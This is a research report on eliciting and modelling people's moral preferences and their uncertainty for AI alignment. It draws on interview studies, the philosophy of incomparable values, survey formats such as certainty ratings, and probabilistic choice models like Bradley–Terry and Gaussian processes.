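A coin-flip option shows that someone would rather not choose, but not why. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, a separate study from the repeated kidney sessions, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained the decisions aloud. The researchers built one pair around features the participant had called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and Boerstler and colleagues had found unsteady answers on them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

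Six of the 20 people said they were unsure about their judgements. Four people said they needed more information about the patients, which might change their decision. Two others gave reasons that did not form a clear or consistent strategy.

Answers may also be unsteady because the profiles leave out a great deal, such as how old a patient's children are. If someone imagines toddlers on Monday and teenagers on Thursday, her answer may change even though her values haven't. Adding the children's ages to the question could make her answers steady.

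Four participants changed their opinions as they talked. When the interviewer asked two of them for their reasons, they reconsidered whether dependents should count. Another had called working hours irrelevant but later used them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the operation. These people already had the information and were still working out how much it mattered.

One participant felt that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out" and so decided by time spent waiting, which sounds like a near tie. Another liked the idea of a computer making the calculation because they could then follow its answer without feeling guilty. This is close to what psychologists describe as not wanting to "play god".

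The interviews show that these reasons occur, but they don't measure how common they are, because Keswani and colleagues deliberately chose hard comparisons and people who felt unsure may not have said so. The researchers also note that participants may have relied on considerations they never mentioned.

### When the facts are in and the choice is still hard

Some choices seem to stay hard no matter how much a person knows. The standard example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to decide between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), note that he would not learn whether patriotic duties outweigh a son's duties by studying the options further or asking experts.

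The terminology is confusing because many philosophers use "incommensurable" for what this report calls "incomparable". Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, prefers to use "incommensurable" for values with no common unit of measurement. A missing unit does not by itself make a choice hard. Nobody can say how many slices of apple pie a lifetime's achievement is worth, but the achievement is clearly better.

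Philosophers disagree about how to explain the hard cases. Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. He holds that neither is better and that they are not equally good, so they cannot be compared, and that it is rational to choose either.

Ruth Chang thinks that such options can be compared, but that they can relate in a fourth way besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being "on a par". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out her main argument, which starts from the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. It uses an imaginary row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that one small difference in a single respect cannot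 turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so we can work back up the row and conclude that Michelangelo can be compared with Mozart too. The weakness is that small differences can add up. The same reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove, one at a time.

John Broome explains hard comparisons by vagueness. Some people are clearly bald and others clearly not, but for some in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and counting their hairs would not help. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but this argument relies on a principle about comparisons to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. His explanation of hard comparisons does not depend on that claim, and it has the advantage of using vagueness,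 which we already know exists.

Levi, who wrote about decisions under unresolved conflict, traces the difficulty to the person choosing, who may not have settled how to balance her values by the time she must act. He argues that her choice can still be rational if it is "admissible", which roughly means that it is best under at least one way of balancing her values that she hasn't ruled out.

The remaining view is that one option really is better, or they are equal, and we just can't tell. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, replies with an example. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you right now. You are the authority on that, so it is hard to see what information you could be missing. The reply is less convincing for moral values, because people have much less authority over how much privacy matters than over how a pie tastes. As the interviews show, they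 can discover within minutes that they had misjudged what they care about.

The dispute between Raz, Chang and Broome matters less to someone building a model than it does to philosophers. If any of them is right about a pair of options, giving each option one precise number misrepresents how they compare, and more facts will not settle the choice. On the ignorance view, more evidence might settle it, and on Levi's view, more thought might too. In practice, the modeller therefore needs to know whether facts or reflection would change the person's answer.

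### The small-improvement test

Adding a month's wages to one side of the migration choice was an example of the small-improvement test, which philosophers use to tell a hard comparison from a tie. In Chang's version, you make the pie taste better by adding whipped cream. If it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet, the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good.

The test also shows why developers should not record incomparable options as ties. If the sorbet gets the same score as both the plain pie and the pie with cream, then the two pies must have the same score, even though you prefer the one with cream.

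Chang advises making the improvement big enough that you definitely notice it, adding a second dollop and some cinnamon if necessary. But an improvement that is too big, such as free dessert for life, would settle almost any choice, however hard the original comparison was.

Real answers are noisy, so a researcher would have to run the test on choice frequencies. Suppose one assistant keeps any worrying messages private and deletes them after a month, while another alerts someone. The respondent picks the private assistant six times out of ten, a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.41. The researcher then improves the private assistant to delete messages after a week, and the respondent prefers this version to the original 19 times out of 20, a gap of 2.94. If one scale of scores described her, the gaps would add up to 3.35, and she would choose the improved private assistant over the alerting one about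 97% of the time. If she still chooses it only about 60% of the time, a single scale with equal noise in every comparison cannot describe her. Twenty more answers would be plenty to tell 60% from 97%.

However, this result would not prove incomparability. Two versions of the same assistant are easy to compare because they differ in only one respect. Weighing privacy against safety is harder, and she may simply make more errors.

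Ignorance can also produce the same result. If two closed boxes contain unknown sums of money, adding a dollar to one does not settle which to take, even though the sums are comparable. Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument* that the test also cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. If it is indeterminate whether the pie is better than the sorbet, it may well remain so after we add the cream. People who have no opinion, or who refuse to decide, may ignore a small improvement too. The test rules out an exact tie but leaves most other explanations open.

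### What behaviour can reveal

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that data about people's behaviour rarely distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. Suppose someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. She may prefer Lisbon, or she may find the cities incomparable and have picked one arbitrarily. She may also have found the choice hard at first, then reached a preference by thinking it over. The record of her choice is the same in all three cases, so an AI system trained on such records cannot reliably learn what she values.

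Measuring the system's own uncertainty doesn't show why someone is unsure. A model might give each city a 50% chance because the cities are tied, because information is missing, or because the cities can't be compared.

Wang also considers adding an "incommensurable" option to surveys, alongside one for "equal". He objects that respondents would have to distinguish between incommensurability, indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work. Researchers could survey only specialists who understand the distinctions, but such a small group would not represent the public.

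Wang is right that one click for each pair, which is all the data most developers have, cannot clearly separate incomparability from equality. His stronger claim, that choices alone can never do so, goes too far. The small-improvement test can consist entirely of choices, and Chang notes that the statistician Leonard Savage used a version of it in 1954 as a behavioural test for indifference. A researcher can also observe what people do when they get more facts, more time, or the chance to let someone else decide. But Wang's conclusion does hold for the finest distinctions, since no pattern of choices seems to distinguish Raz's view from Broome's, or either of them from ignorance that nobody can remedy.

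Respondents also don't need to learn any philosophy, which weakens the objection to surveys. A researcher can ask ordinary questions, such as whether a small bonus would settle the matter, and work out the category from the answers. The table lists follow-up questions that would point to each condition and what a modeller could then do. These suggestions follow from the research and arguments above, but none of the studies tested them as a set.

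| Condition | What would reveal it | What the modeller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Near tie | A small improvement to either option settles the choice | Give the options nearly equal scores and accept either |
| Conflict between values | She gives a clear answer for each value alone, but the answers point in opposite directions | Record her judgement on each value separately, and allow time for weighing them |
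| Incomparability | Small improvements to either option do not settle the choice, even with the facts and time to think | Leave the pair unranked instead of recording a tie |
| Two bad or two good options | She decides more easily once both options get better, if they were bad, or worse, if they were good | Record how acceptable each option is, and look for a third option if both are bad |
| Reluctance to take responsibility | She can say which outcome she hopes somebody else will choose | Record which way she leans, and separately that she does not want to decide |
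| Ignorance of the facts | Her answer becomes steady once she has the missing fact | Supply the fact, or record what she would choose under each possibility |
| Uncertainty about her own values | Her answer changes after reflection, although the facts do not | Treat her early answers as provisional and ask again later |
| No opinion | She can give no reason and does not mind which option wins | Give the answer little or no weight |

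Researchers should supply any missing facts before they try a small improvement, because a lack of information can make options look incomparable. They should also ask whether the person cares which option wins before treating her indifference to the improvement as a sign of a hard choice. Someone who has no opinion about the assistant will not care how soon it deletes its messages.

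## Asking how strongly and how surely people prefer

An answer of just "A" or "B" doesn't show how strongly or how surely someone prefers it, partly because nobody asked. Researchers can ask in many ways, each with its own drawbacks and typical failure. The table below gives eight formats, worded for the choice between keeping a worrying message private and alerting someone.

| Format | Sample wording | What it measures | Extra cost | Typical failure |
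|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Should the assistant keep the message private or alert someone?" | Which option she picks | None | People with no opinion pick something anyway |
| "Equal" or "undecided" option | "Private, alert, equally good, or can't decide?" | Whether she is willing to choose | Almost none | People who lean one way use it to avoid a hard choice |
| Graded choice | "Is that slightly better or much better?" | Strength, roughly | One click | One person's "much" is another's "slightly" |
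| Certainty rating | "From 0 to 10, how sure are you that this is what you prefer?" | Confidence | One click | People use the numbers differently |
| Range | "At which levels of danger are you sure it should stay silent, sure it should alert someone, or not sure?" | How she trades one value against the other, and how precisely she knows it | A minute or more | The levels on the list influence the answer |
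| Willingness to pay | "Would you pay $5 a month for an assistant that keeps such messages private?" | Strength, in money | One question for each price | People agree to pay more than they really would, and the rich can afford more |
| Fixed budget | "Divide 100 points among privacy, safety, honesty and kindness" | Strength relative to the other items | A minute or more | Unsure people split the points evenly |
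| Repeated question | The same question, days later | Stability | A second session | People drop out, or remember their earlier answer |

"Equally good" and "can't decide" should be separate options, because otherwise someone who can't compare the outcomes would have to report a tie. The coin-flip experiment suggested that a person who chooses either option may still lean toward one outcome.

### Three formats for privacy and safety

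Given a graded choice, the respondent who picks privacy six times out of ten might say that keeping the message private is "slightly better", and rate her certainty at 4 out of 10. The woman who feels that privacy matters far more than safety, but suspects she is repeating her father's opinion, might say "much better" and also rate her certainty at 4. A researcher who had only the certainty ratings could not tell the two apart, and one who had only the graded choices would take the second woman's preference for a firm one.

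A range question can show how the respondent trades privacy against safety. The researcher lists several probabilities, from 1% to 50%, that the sender will hurt somebody. The respondent is sure that the assistant should stay silent at 5% or below and alert someone at 30% or above. She is unsure in between, but if she had to name a switching point, she would say 15%.

A little algebra turns these answers into weights. Let B be how bad she thinks it is to reveal the message, and H how bad she thinks the violence would be. If an alert always prevents the violence, then at a chance p of violence, staying silent does p × H of harm on average and sending an alert does B. The two are equal when H/B = 1/p. Her switching point of 15% means she considers the violence about 6.7 times as bad as the breach of privacy. Her unsure range means the figure could be anything from 3.3 to 20.

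### Imprecise prices for gambles

Economists call the "not sure" part of such an answer an imprecision interval. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, measured these intervals for gambles, such as one that offers a 60% chance of £35 and pays £17 otherwise. Participants compared this gamble with every sum from £17 to £35, in 50p steps. They marked the sums where they were sure they preferred the gamble, those where they were sure they preferred the money, and any in between where they weren't sure. Then they drew a line where they would switch between the gamble and the money. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the comparisons at random and gave each participant the option they had chosen in it, so a careless line could cost them money. Participants earned nothing extra for reporting their doubts accurately.

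The analysis covers 79 people and 33 gambles. On average, 87% of the people who valued a gamble reported some imprecision. A sceptic might object that these people guessed the purpose of the study and, to please the researchers, reported doubt on either side of a price they were sure of.

The widths of the intervals are evidence against this. In one series of gambles, the gap between the two prizes grew from £4 to £24, and the average interval stayed at about a quarter of the gap. This is weak evidence on its own, because the tables also grew from 9 rows to 49, and people may simply mark a quarter of any table. But in other series, where all the tables were the same length, the interval shrank to about 15% of the gap when one result was nearly certain, which should make a gamble easier to value.

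Participants valued 14 of the gambles twice in the same session. The average interval width changed by only about half a percent, so practice did not noticeably reduce their doubt. Across the 14 gambles, average interval width accounted for 82% of the variation in how unstable the switching points were. The link was much weaker for individual answers. After allowing for the features of the gamble, an interval £1 wider was associated with a switching point that moved about 11p further, and the whole model explained only a tenth of the variation. Imprecision intervals therefore seem to be a good guide to which questions people find hard, but they poorly predict how far one person's next answer will move.

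Imprecision is also different from irrationality. Cubitt and colleagues found little evidence that imprecision explains the well-known ways people violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

### One question about certainty

Filling in a table for every question takes a long time. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, used a single follow-up question instead. In their main experiment on gambles, 500 people stated how much money a gamble was worth to them, then how certain they were, from 0% to 100%, that its true value to them was within 50 cents of that amount. Enke and Graeber call the shortfall from 100% "cognitive uncertainty", meaning a person's doubt about which decision is best for her.

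People reported some uncertainty about 83% of their valuations. When they valued the same gamble again, they reported similar uncertainty (a correlation of 0.70). Their two valuations also tended to be further apart when they were less certain, though this correlation was only 0.27. So people know something about how noisy their answers are, but a single uncertainty rating is a weak guide to how noisy a particular answer is.

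The experimenters also made some problems harder on purpose, for example by writing a chance of winning as (7×6/2 − 11)%. Participants then reported more uncertainty, which supports the measure. But the result also means that people may report low certainty about a value question because it is badly written. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that their question combines many sources of doubt, from not knowing one's own preferences to trouble with the calculation.

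Uncertain people also gave answers nearer the middle. People who reported no uncertainty raised their valuation of a gamble by about 7.3% of the prize for every 10 percentage points added to the chance of winning. People who reported 50% uncertainty raised it by only about 4%. Something similar could easily happen with a budget of points. A person who gives privacy 50 points and safety 50 may think they matter equally, or may have no idea and settle on the middle. A certainty rating after the allocation would help distinguish the two.

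Neuroscientists have found a similar link between confidence and later choices. Benedetto De Martino and colleagues studied people's confidence in their choices in 2013. In 2016, Tomas Folke, De Martino and colleagues reported that people choosing between snacks were more likely to change their minds when the same choice came up again if their confidence had been low the first time. The effect was strongest in people whose confidence reports were most accurate.

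### "Much better" and "slightly better" three days later

Gambles and snacks differ greatly from the data developers use to train AI systems. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest on chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. They chose from "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better".

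Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%).

The gap is in the expected direction, but the sample is very small. If strength made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats 75 answers from ten people as independent. The researchers nevertheless left the "slightly" answers out of the data for their reward model. They should have run a larger retest first, especially as a quarter of the "much better" answers did not hold either.

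### Certainty and real purchases

The best check on a stated preference is whether people act on it when they have to give something up. Economists have run this check on contingent valuation, a survey method for pricing things that have no ordinary market, such as a cleaner environment. Respondents typically get a description of the good and a price, and say whether they would pay it. More people say yes than would really pay, which economists call hypothetical bias.

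In *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods*, Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997) asked people whether they would donate towards an unfamiliar environmental good, and then how certain they were of their answer. They also collected real donations. They concluded that the certainty question was a promising way to identify who would actually donate.

Karen Blumenschein and colleagues used a simpler follow-up, asking people who said yes whether they were "probably sure" or "definitely sure". In several studies, hypothetical answers matched real purchases when the researchers counted only the "definitely sure" yeses. Their 2008 study offered a diabetes management programme at different prices. When they analysed the "definitely sure" yeses together with the noes, a higher price clearly made people less likely to say yes. When they used the "probably sure" yeses instead,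 price had no statistically significant effect, so people who are only "probably sure" may hardly be considering the price.

A scale from 1 to 10 gives finer answers, but researchers must then choose how high a rating has to be to count. Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, compared the two formats in experiments on programmes for diabetes, asthma and high blood lipids. The cut-offs that matched either "definitely sure" answers or real purchases were always near 10. They report a cut-off of 8 in Champ and colleagues' work, and cite another study where even "probably yes" gave the best match. A cut-off that works for one good and group of people may therefore fail for another.

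Blomquist and colleagues also estimated how likely a hypothetical yes was to become a real one. They used 118 people who had said yes to an imaginary offer of chocolates, sunglasses or the blood-lipid programme, and then received the same offer for real. Their formula is

P(real purchase) = Φ(−4.635 + 0.530 × certainty + 1.869 × share who say yes)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 0.5. The formula uses the share of people who say yes at a given price as a proxy for how attractive that price is. If that share is 17%, as it was for the diabetes programme at $80, the formula gives someone with a certainty of 10 an 84% chance of buying. The chance is 47% at a certainty of 8 and 5% at a certainty of 5. These figures are rough, because the sample was small and did not include the diabetes programme, but they show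 that dividing a certainty rating by ten can give a badly wrong probability.

All the errors came from people who said yes. In the experiments that made a real offer after a hypothetical one, 212 people said no at first, and none of them went on to buy. Saying yes to an imaginary purchase is free and more pleasant than saying no. A survey about values may have the same problem wherever one answer sounds nobler, so a developer should worry more about doubtful answers that favour the nobler side.

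However, researchers can't calibrate most value questions this way, because no purchase shows whether someone prefers honesty to kindness. They can compare ratings with repeated answers instead, but this is a weaker check because someone can exaggerate consistently.

### Different uses of the same scale

In Enke and Graeber's experiments, just over half of the variation in reported uncertainty came from differences between people, not between problems. Some people may be less sure about everything, while others may just avoid the top of any scale.

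Women reported more uncertainty than men, by about 5 to 11 percentage points depending on the task. If a developer gives less weight to less certain answers, women's values will count for less, even if they know their own values just as well as men do.

One remedy is to compare each person's ratings only with her own average. A 7 then suggests doubt from someone who usually answers 9, but confidence from someone who usually answers 5. But this also removes any real difference between a person who has thought hard about every question and one who has thought about none. A better remedy, where the data allow it, is to check separately for each group how often people who chose a given rating give the same answer when they see the question again. If women repeat the answers they rated 7 as often as men repeat the answers they rated 8, the developer should treat those ratings alike.

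### Exaggeration and limited budgets

People who expect their answers to influence a system have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers privacy can click "much better" without giving anything up. Asking people how much they would pay doesn't solve this if the payment is imaginary. *An alternative approach for eliciting willingness-to-pay* notes that when surveys ask people to name a sum, many say zero or don't answer, while others give very high figures, perhaps strategically.

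A fixed budget limits exaggeration, since points that go to privacy can't go to honesty. But a person may put all 100 points on the one question where she expects to lose. Quadratic voting discourages this by making each extra vote on the same question cost more credits. One vote costs 1 credit, 2 votes cost 4, 5 cost 25 and 10 cost 100. Someone with 100 credits can buy 10 votes on a single question, or 5 on each of four questions. The nth vote costs 2n − 1 credits, so a person who buys votes until the next one isn't worth the credits ends up with votes roughly in proportion to how much she cares.

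Both kinds of budget measure strength only relative to the other items on the list. Someone who cares deeply about all four values and someone who barely cares about any of them could divide their 100 credits in the same way.

### Answers shaped by the question

If a survey first asks whether people would pay $50, their later answers tend to stay near $50. Bhattacharya and Isen (2008), in *On Inferring Demand for Health Care in the Presence of Anchoring*, discuss this anchoring effect together with acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes. These problems matter for questions such as "Should privacy come first?", where it would be safer to name both options.

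The format of a question can also change the answer. *Which response format reveals the truth about donations to a public good?* (Brown, Champ and colleagues, 1996) compared asking people to name a donation with asking them to accept or refuse a fixed one, using real payments for some people and imaginary payments for others. The format mattered far more when the payments were imaginary. Questions about values nearly always resemble the imaginary case, so developers should expect the format to affect the answers considerably.

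Developers can at least measure how much the list affects people's answers. *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) varied the first price in a health survey between three groups to study its effect. A developer could do the same with the range question by showing some respondents chances of violence from 1% to 50% and others from 0.1% to 10%. If the second group's switching points are much lower, part of the answer is coming from the list.

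### Help in putting vague values into words

Better scales don't help a person who hasn't worked out what a value means to her. She may be certain that an assistant should be respectful but not know what that requires in a particular case.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chat system to help people work out how they judge behaviour. In their first study, 21 participants watched a few varied scenes of a simulated farm worker that could pick apples and collect garbage on its own land and its neighbours', and explained whether it was acting respectfully. A language model then guessed what they were basing their judgements on, such as whether the worker stayed on its own land, and suggested other things they might consider, such as whether it stole apples. Participants could correct the guess and revise their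 explanations. Finally, the system asked about a scene that was hard for it to classify. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average.

People meant very different things by "respectful". The researchers counted 12 considerations in the participants' explanations. One person used a single consideration, three people used seven, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A researcher who had only asked how important respect was would have treated all of these people as rating the same thing.

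Blair and colleagues then had a language model predict each participant's judgements of 20 new scenes. The model's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on respectful and disrespectful scenes so that guessing scores 50%, was 68% when it was given the whole dialogue and 59% when it was given only the participant's first explanations.

They credit this improvement to reflection. But the whole dialogue also contained more information, including an explanation of an extra scene chosen because the system was unsure about it. A fairer comparison would have given the other model as many explanations, without the suggestions. The suggestions could also create the preference they are supposed to uncover. A participant who had never thought about garbage may start to care about it because the computer brought it up. Researchers should therefore keep the answers from before and after the dialogue,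 and later check which one lasts.

### An order for the questionnaire

The following order puts the simplest questions first, so that the more suggestive formats can't influence them. It draws on the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Give the relevant facts, including how likely the danger is. Begin with an easy practice question that almost everybody answers the same way. Someone who reports low certainty on it is probably using the scale in an unusual way.
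2. Ask for a choice between "keep it private", "alert someone", "equally good" and "can't decide". Swap the order of the first two for half the respondents.
3. If the respondent picks either of the last two, ask which way she would lean if she had to choose, and whether she would mind if the other option won. Record the leaning separately from the original answer.
4. If she picks a side, ask whether it is slightly better or much better.
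5. On the next screen, ask: "Given these facts, how sure are you, from 0 to 10, that this is what you prefer?" Put a few words beside the numbers, such as "definitely sure" beside 10.
6. For the few trade-offs that matter most, add a range question. Ask where she is sure and unsure before asking for a switching point, as Cubitt and colleagues did, and give different respondents different lists.
7. If an answer depends on a vague word such as "respect", let her talk it through, then repeat the choice and keep both answers.
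8. Once she has seen all the questions, give her a fixed budget of votes to divide among them. If she did this earlier, she would not know what else she might want to spend them on.
9. A few days later, repeat some of the questions with her earlier answers hidden. Include questions she was sure about as well as ones she wasn't.

Steps 2 to 5 add only a few clicks to an ordinary forced choice, so a developer can use them for every question and save the slower steps for a small number. The developer can then use the repeats to interpret the ratings. If, in a large enough sample, 80% of answers with a certainty of 7 stay the same when the question is repeated, then a 7 from a similar person on a similar question means her answer has roughly an 80% chance of staying the same, whatever she meant by the rating.

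## Modelling one person's values with probabilities

Repeated answers and certainty ratings are evidence about what a person values. A modeller can use them by assuming that the person has a utility function, which nobody can observe directly, and working out how probable each possible function is given her answers. This requires a rule for how someone with fixed utilities comes to give varying answers, and a way to infer the utilities from the answers.

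### How fixed utilities produce varying answers

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone suggested that how good an option seems to someone varies from moment to moment around a fixed average. When she compares two options, she picks the one that seems better just then. If both options vary independently, following a normal distribution with the same spread σ, then

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 × σ))

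Here u(A) and u(B) are the averages, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the same S-shaped curve used earlier to convert certainty ratings into chances of a real purchase.

In 1959 Duncan Luce, another psychologist, reached a similar formula by assuming that the odds of picking A over B do not depend on which other options are available. Each option then has a positive weight w, and a person picks A over B with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). If each weight is e raised to the option's score, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The same formula follows from Thurstone's idea if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, instead of a normal one. Economists call models of this kind random utility models.

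Luce's assumption fails when some options are near copies of each other. Suppose the respondent picks the private assistant over the alerting one six times out of ten, and a company then offers the same private assistant under a second name. Luce's assumption keeps the odds at 6 to 4 for each private assistant against the alerting one, so the alerting one's share falls from 40% to 25%. But she would probably choose it as often as before and split her other choices between the copies. Models that let the noise in similar options be correlated can avoid this mistake. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) mention such models in their review in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*.

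Thurstone's and Luce's formulas give nearly the same probabilities for a choice between two options, except when one option is almost always chosen. If someone picks A over B nine times out of ten, and B over C nine times out of ten, Luce's formula predicts that they will pick C over A once in 82 choices, while Thurstone's predicts once in about 190.

### What ten answers show

Bayes' rule gives the way back from answers to utilities:

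P(utilities, given the answers) ∝ P(utilities) × P(answers, given the utilities)

The prior, P(utilities), is how probable the modeller thought those utilities were before hearing any answers. A random utility model gives P(answers, given the utilities).

For a single pair of options, the modeller needs to estimate only p, the rate at which the respondent would pick honesty over kindness in the long run. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After she picks honesty 9 times out of 10, the probability of each rate is proportional to p⁹(1 − p). The probability that she leans towards honesty is the share of the area under this curve where p is above 0.5, which is 99.4%. She picks privacy over safety 6 times out of 10, so that curve is p⁶(1 − p)⁴, and the probability that she leans towards privacy is 72.6%.

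| Times she picked an option | Chance that she leans towards it | 95% range for her long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 75% | 16% to 99% |
| 6 of 10 | 73% | 31% to 83% |
| 9 of 10 | 99% | 59% to 98% |
| 600 of 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 57% to 63% |

Someone who picks privacy over safety 600 times out of 1,000 almost certainly leans towards privacy, but she will still pick safety four times out of ten. More answers reduce the modeller's doubt about how she leans without making her choices more consistent. Neither the modeller's doubt nor how often she picks privacy measures her own confidence, so a researcher still has to ask her about it.

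Given her answers, there is a 27% chance that the respondent leans towards safety. This is also different from the 38% chance that someone with no preference, choosing by coin toss, would pick privacy at least six times.

The prior solves the earlier problem with a single win, where the best-fitting score gap grew without limit. With a uniform prior, one answer for honesty leads the modeller to expect honesty two times out of three, not every time. But the prior also affects the results. A modeller who expects most choices to be close might start as if she had seen five answers each way, which would give her 96% for honesty and 67% for privacy.

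These calculations treat the ten answers as independent, which they are not. The respondent may remember her last answer, read an ambiguous word the same way each time, or give several answers in the same week with the same news story on her mind. If her ten answers carry only as much information as five independent ones, the chances fall to about 95% and 66%. If the wording pushes all her answers towards privacy, repeating the question will only make the modeller more confident in a biased estimate.

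Benavoli and Azzimonti show this effect in a simulation where an invented person compares home temperatures. They disturbed the utility of each temperature once, as a draught might, and used the disturbed values in all 80 comparisons. A model that treated the errors in different answers as independent produced a curve with the wrong shape and far too little uncertainty. A model that allowed for the shared disturbance produced a curve closer to the true one, with more uncertainty.

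### Learning a whole curve

Many questions about values involve an amount, such as how likely violence must be before an assistant breaks a confidence. A person then has a utility for every possible amount, and a modeller can't ask about them all. A Gaussian process deals with this by defining a probability distribution over whole utility functions, in which the utilities at any chosen amounts follow a joint normal distribution.

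The modeller first chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the utilities at two points x and x′ are related. A common one is

k(x, x′) = e^(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ controls how smooth the curves are. Benavoli and Azzimonti set it to 1.5 degrees for Alice, so the utilities of temperatures 1 degree apart have a correlation of 0.80, and those 5 degrees apart are almost uncorrelated. Before she answers anything, every smooth curve is possible. Each answer then makes the curves that fit it more probable and the others less so. The average of the curves, weighted by probability, is the modeller's estimate, and their spread at any temperature shows how uncertain the estimate is there.

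Alice's true curve had three peaks between 10 and 25 degrees, because she likes different temperatures for exercising, working and relaxing. After 19 comparisons, none of which included 18 degrees, the model's probabilities did not clearly favour 18 or 20. After 40, the probability that she preferred 20 was close to 1, although she still had not compared the two directly. The method also worked when the researchers added errors to her answers.

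The current estimate can also help choose the next question. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) alternates between updating a Gaussian process and asking the user for another comparison. Choosing questions this way is useful when a person will answer only a few dozen. Exact Gaussian process calculations take about a thousand times as long with ten times as many answers, but faster approximations exist.

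Assuming smoothness can be a mistake when modelling moral values, though it is reasonable for temperatures. Someone who thinks an assistant should never read private messages may see an enormous difference between reading none and reading one, and hardly any between one and a hundred. A Gaussian process with a long length scale would smooth out that jump, and could make wrong predictions with high confidence near it.

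*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives developers a reason to keep the full distribution rather than only the best estimate. It studies an assistant that learns from a person's choices and can then act, do nothing, or leave the decision to her. The paper proves that if she sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utilities.

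### Weak preferences and careless answers

As with the rationality parameter, a modeller can infer only the ratio of the utility gap to the noise from a person's choices, even with a Bayesian approach. If the modeller puts separate priors on the gap and the noise, the data will narrow down their ratio, but the size of each, given that ratio, will depend only on the priors.

Carelessness can also look like a weak preference. Suppose someone strongly prefers privacy, but reads only one question in five and clicks at random on the others. She will pick privacy 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time, the same as the respondent. A developer who treats her as nearly indifferent will badly misjudge her values.

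Easy questions can expose this kind of carelessness, because she would get even an obvious one wrong 40% of the time. In the smaller of the repeated kidney studies, people were almost perfectly consistent on clear comparisons, so they could have clicked at random on at most about 2% of them.

But the modeller can't tell from an easy question how noisy the answers to a hard one are. If the respondent's answers to both questions are equally noisy, the noise cancels out when the modeller compares the two gaps, and the respondent's preference for honesty over kindness is about five times as strong as their preference for privacy over safety. If the answers about privacy and safety are twice as noisy, the ratio is only about two and a half. Comparing two people is harder still, because one may care ten times as much as the other but also be ten times as erratic, and their choices would then look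 the same. The modeller therefore needs separate evidence of strength, such as graded answers or a budget of votes.

Forcing a person to choose between incomparable options adds more apparent noise. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the resulting reversals count as mistakes in a model with a single utility function, but need not in a model that allows for incomparability.

### Strong preferences can make predictions fragile

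Developers also use random utility models to predict choices nobody has made. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that these predictions can be very fragile when they rest on near-certain preferences.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person picks A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Suppose A is an assistant that tells people hard truths, B is one that lies to save time, and C is one that keeps people's secrets. A person picks A over B 98% of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1, and picks B over C 2% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 49. The product is 1, so the model predicts a 50% chance of picking A over C. If the person instead picks A over B 99% of the time, those odds become 99 to 1, the product becomes 99/49, and the predicted chance rises to 67%.

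In 100 answers, 98% and 99% differ by only one answer, so it is hard to tell them apart. It is similarly hard to tell which of two grandmasters is better from how often each beats a beginner.

Xu and Kankanhalli work out exactly when this happens. Write p for the probability of A over B and q for the probability of B over C. The rate at which the prediction for A over C changes as p changes is

q(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)²

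At p = 0.98 and q = 0.02, this rate is about 13, so a small error in p becomes an error about 13 times as large in the prediction. For the rate to exceed some number M above 1, either q must be below 1/(1 + M) and p close enough to 1, or q must be near 1 and p near 0. When q is 0.02, the rate exceeds 10 once p is above about 0.975. The rate is therefore high only when A and C are both far better than B or both far worse. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that the rate has no upper limit in any model where choices depend smoothly on score differences and approach certainty as the difference grows, so switching from Luce's formula to Thurstone's would not remove the problem.

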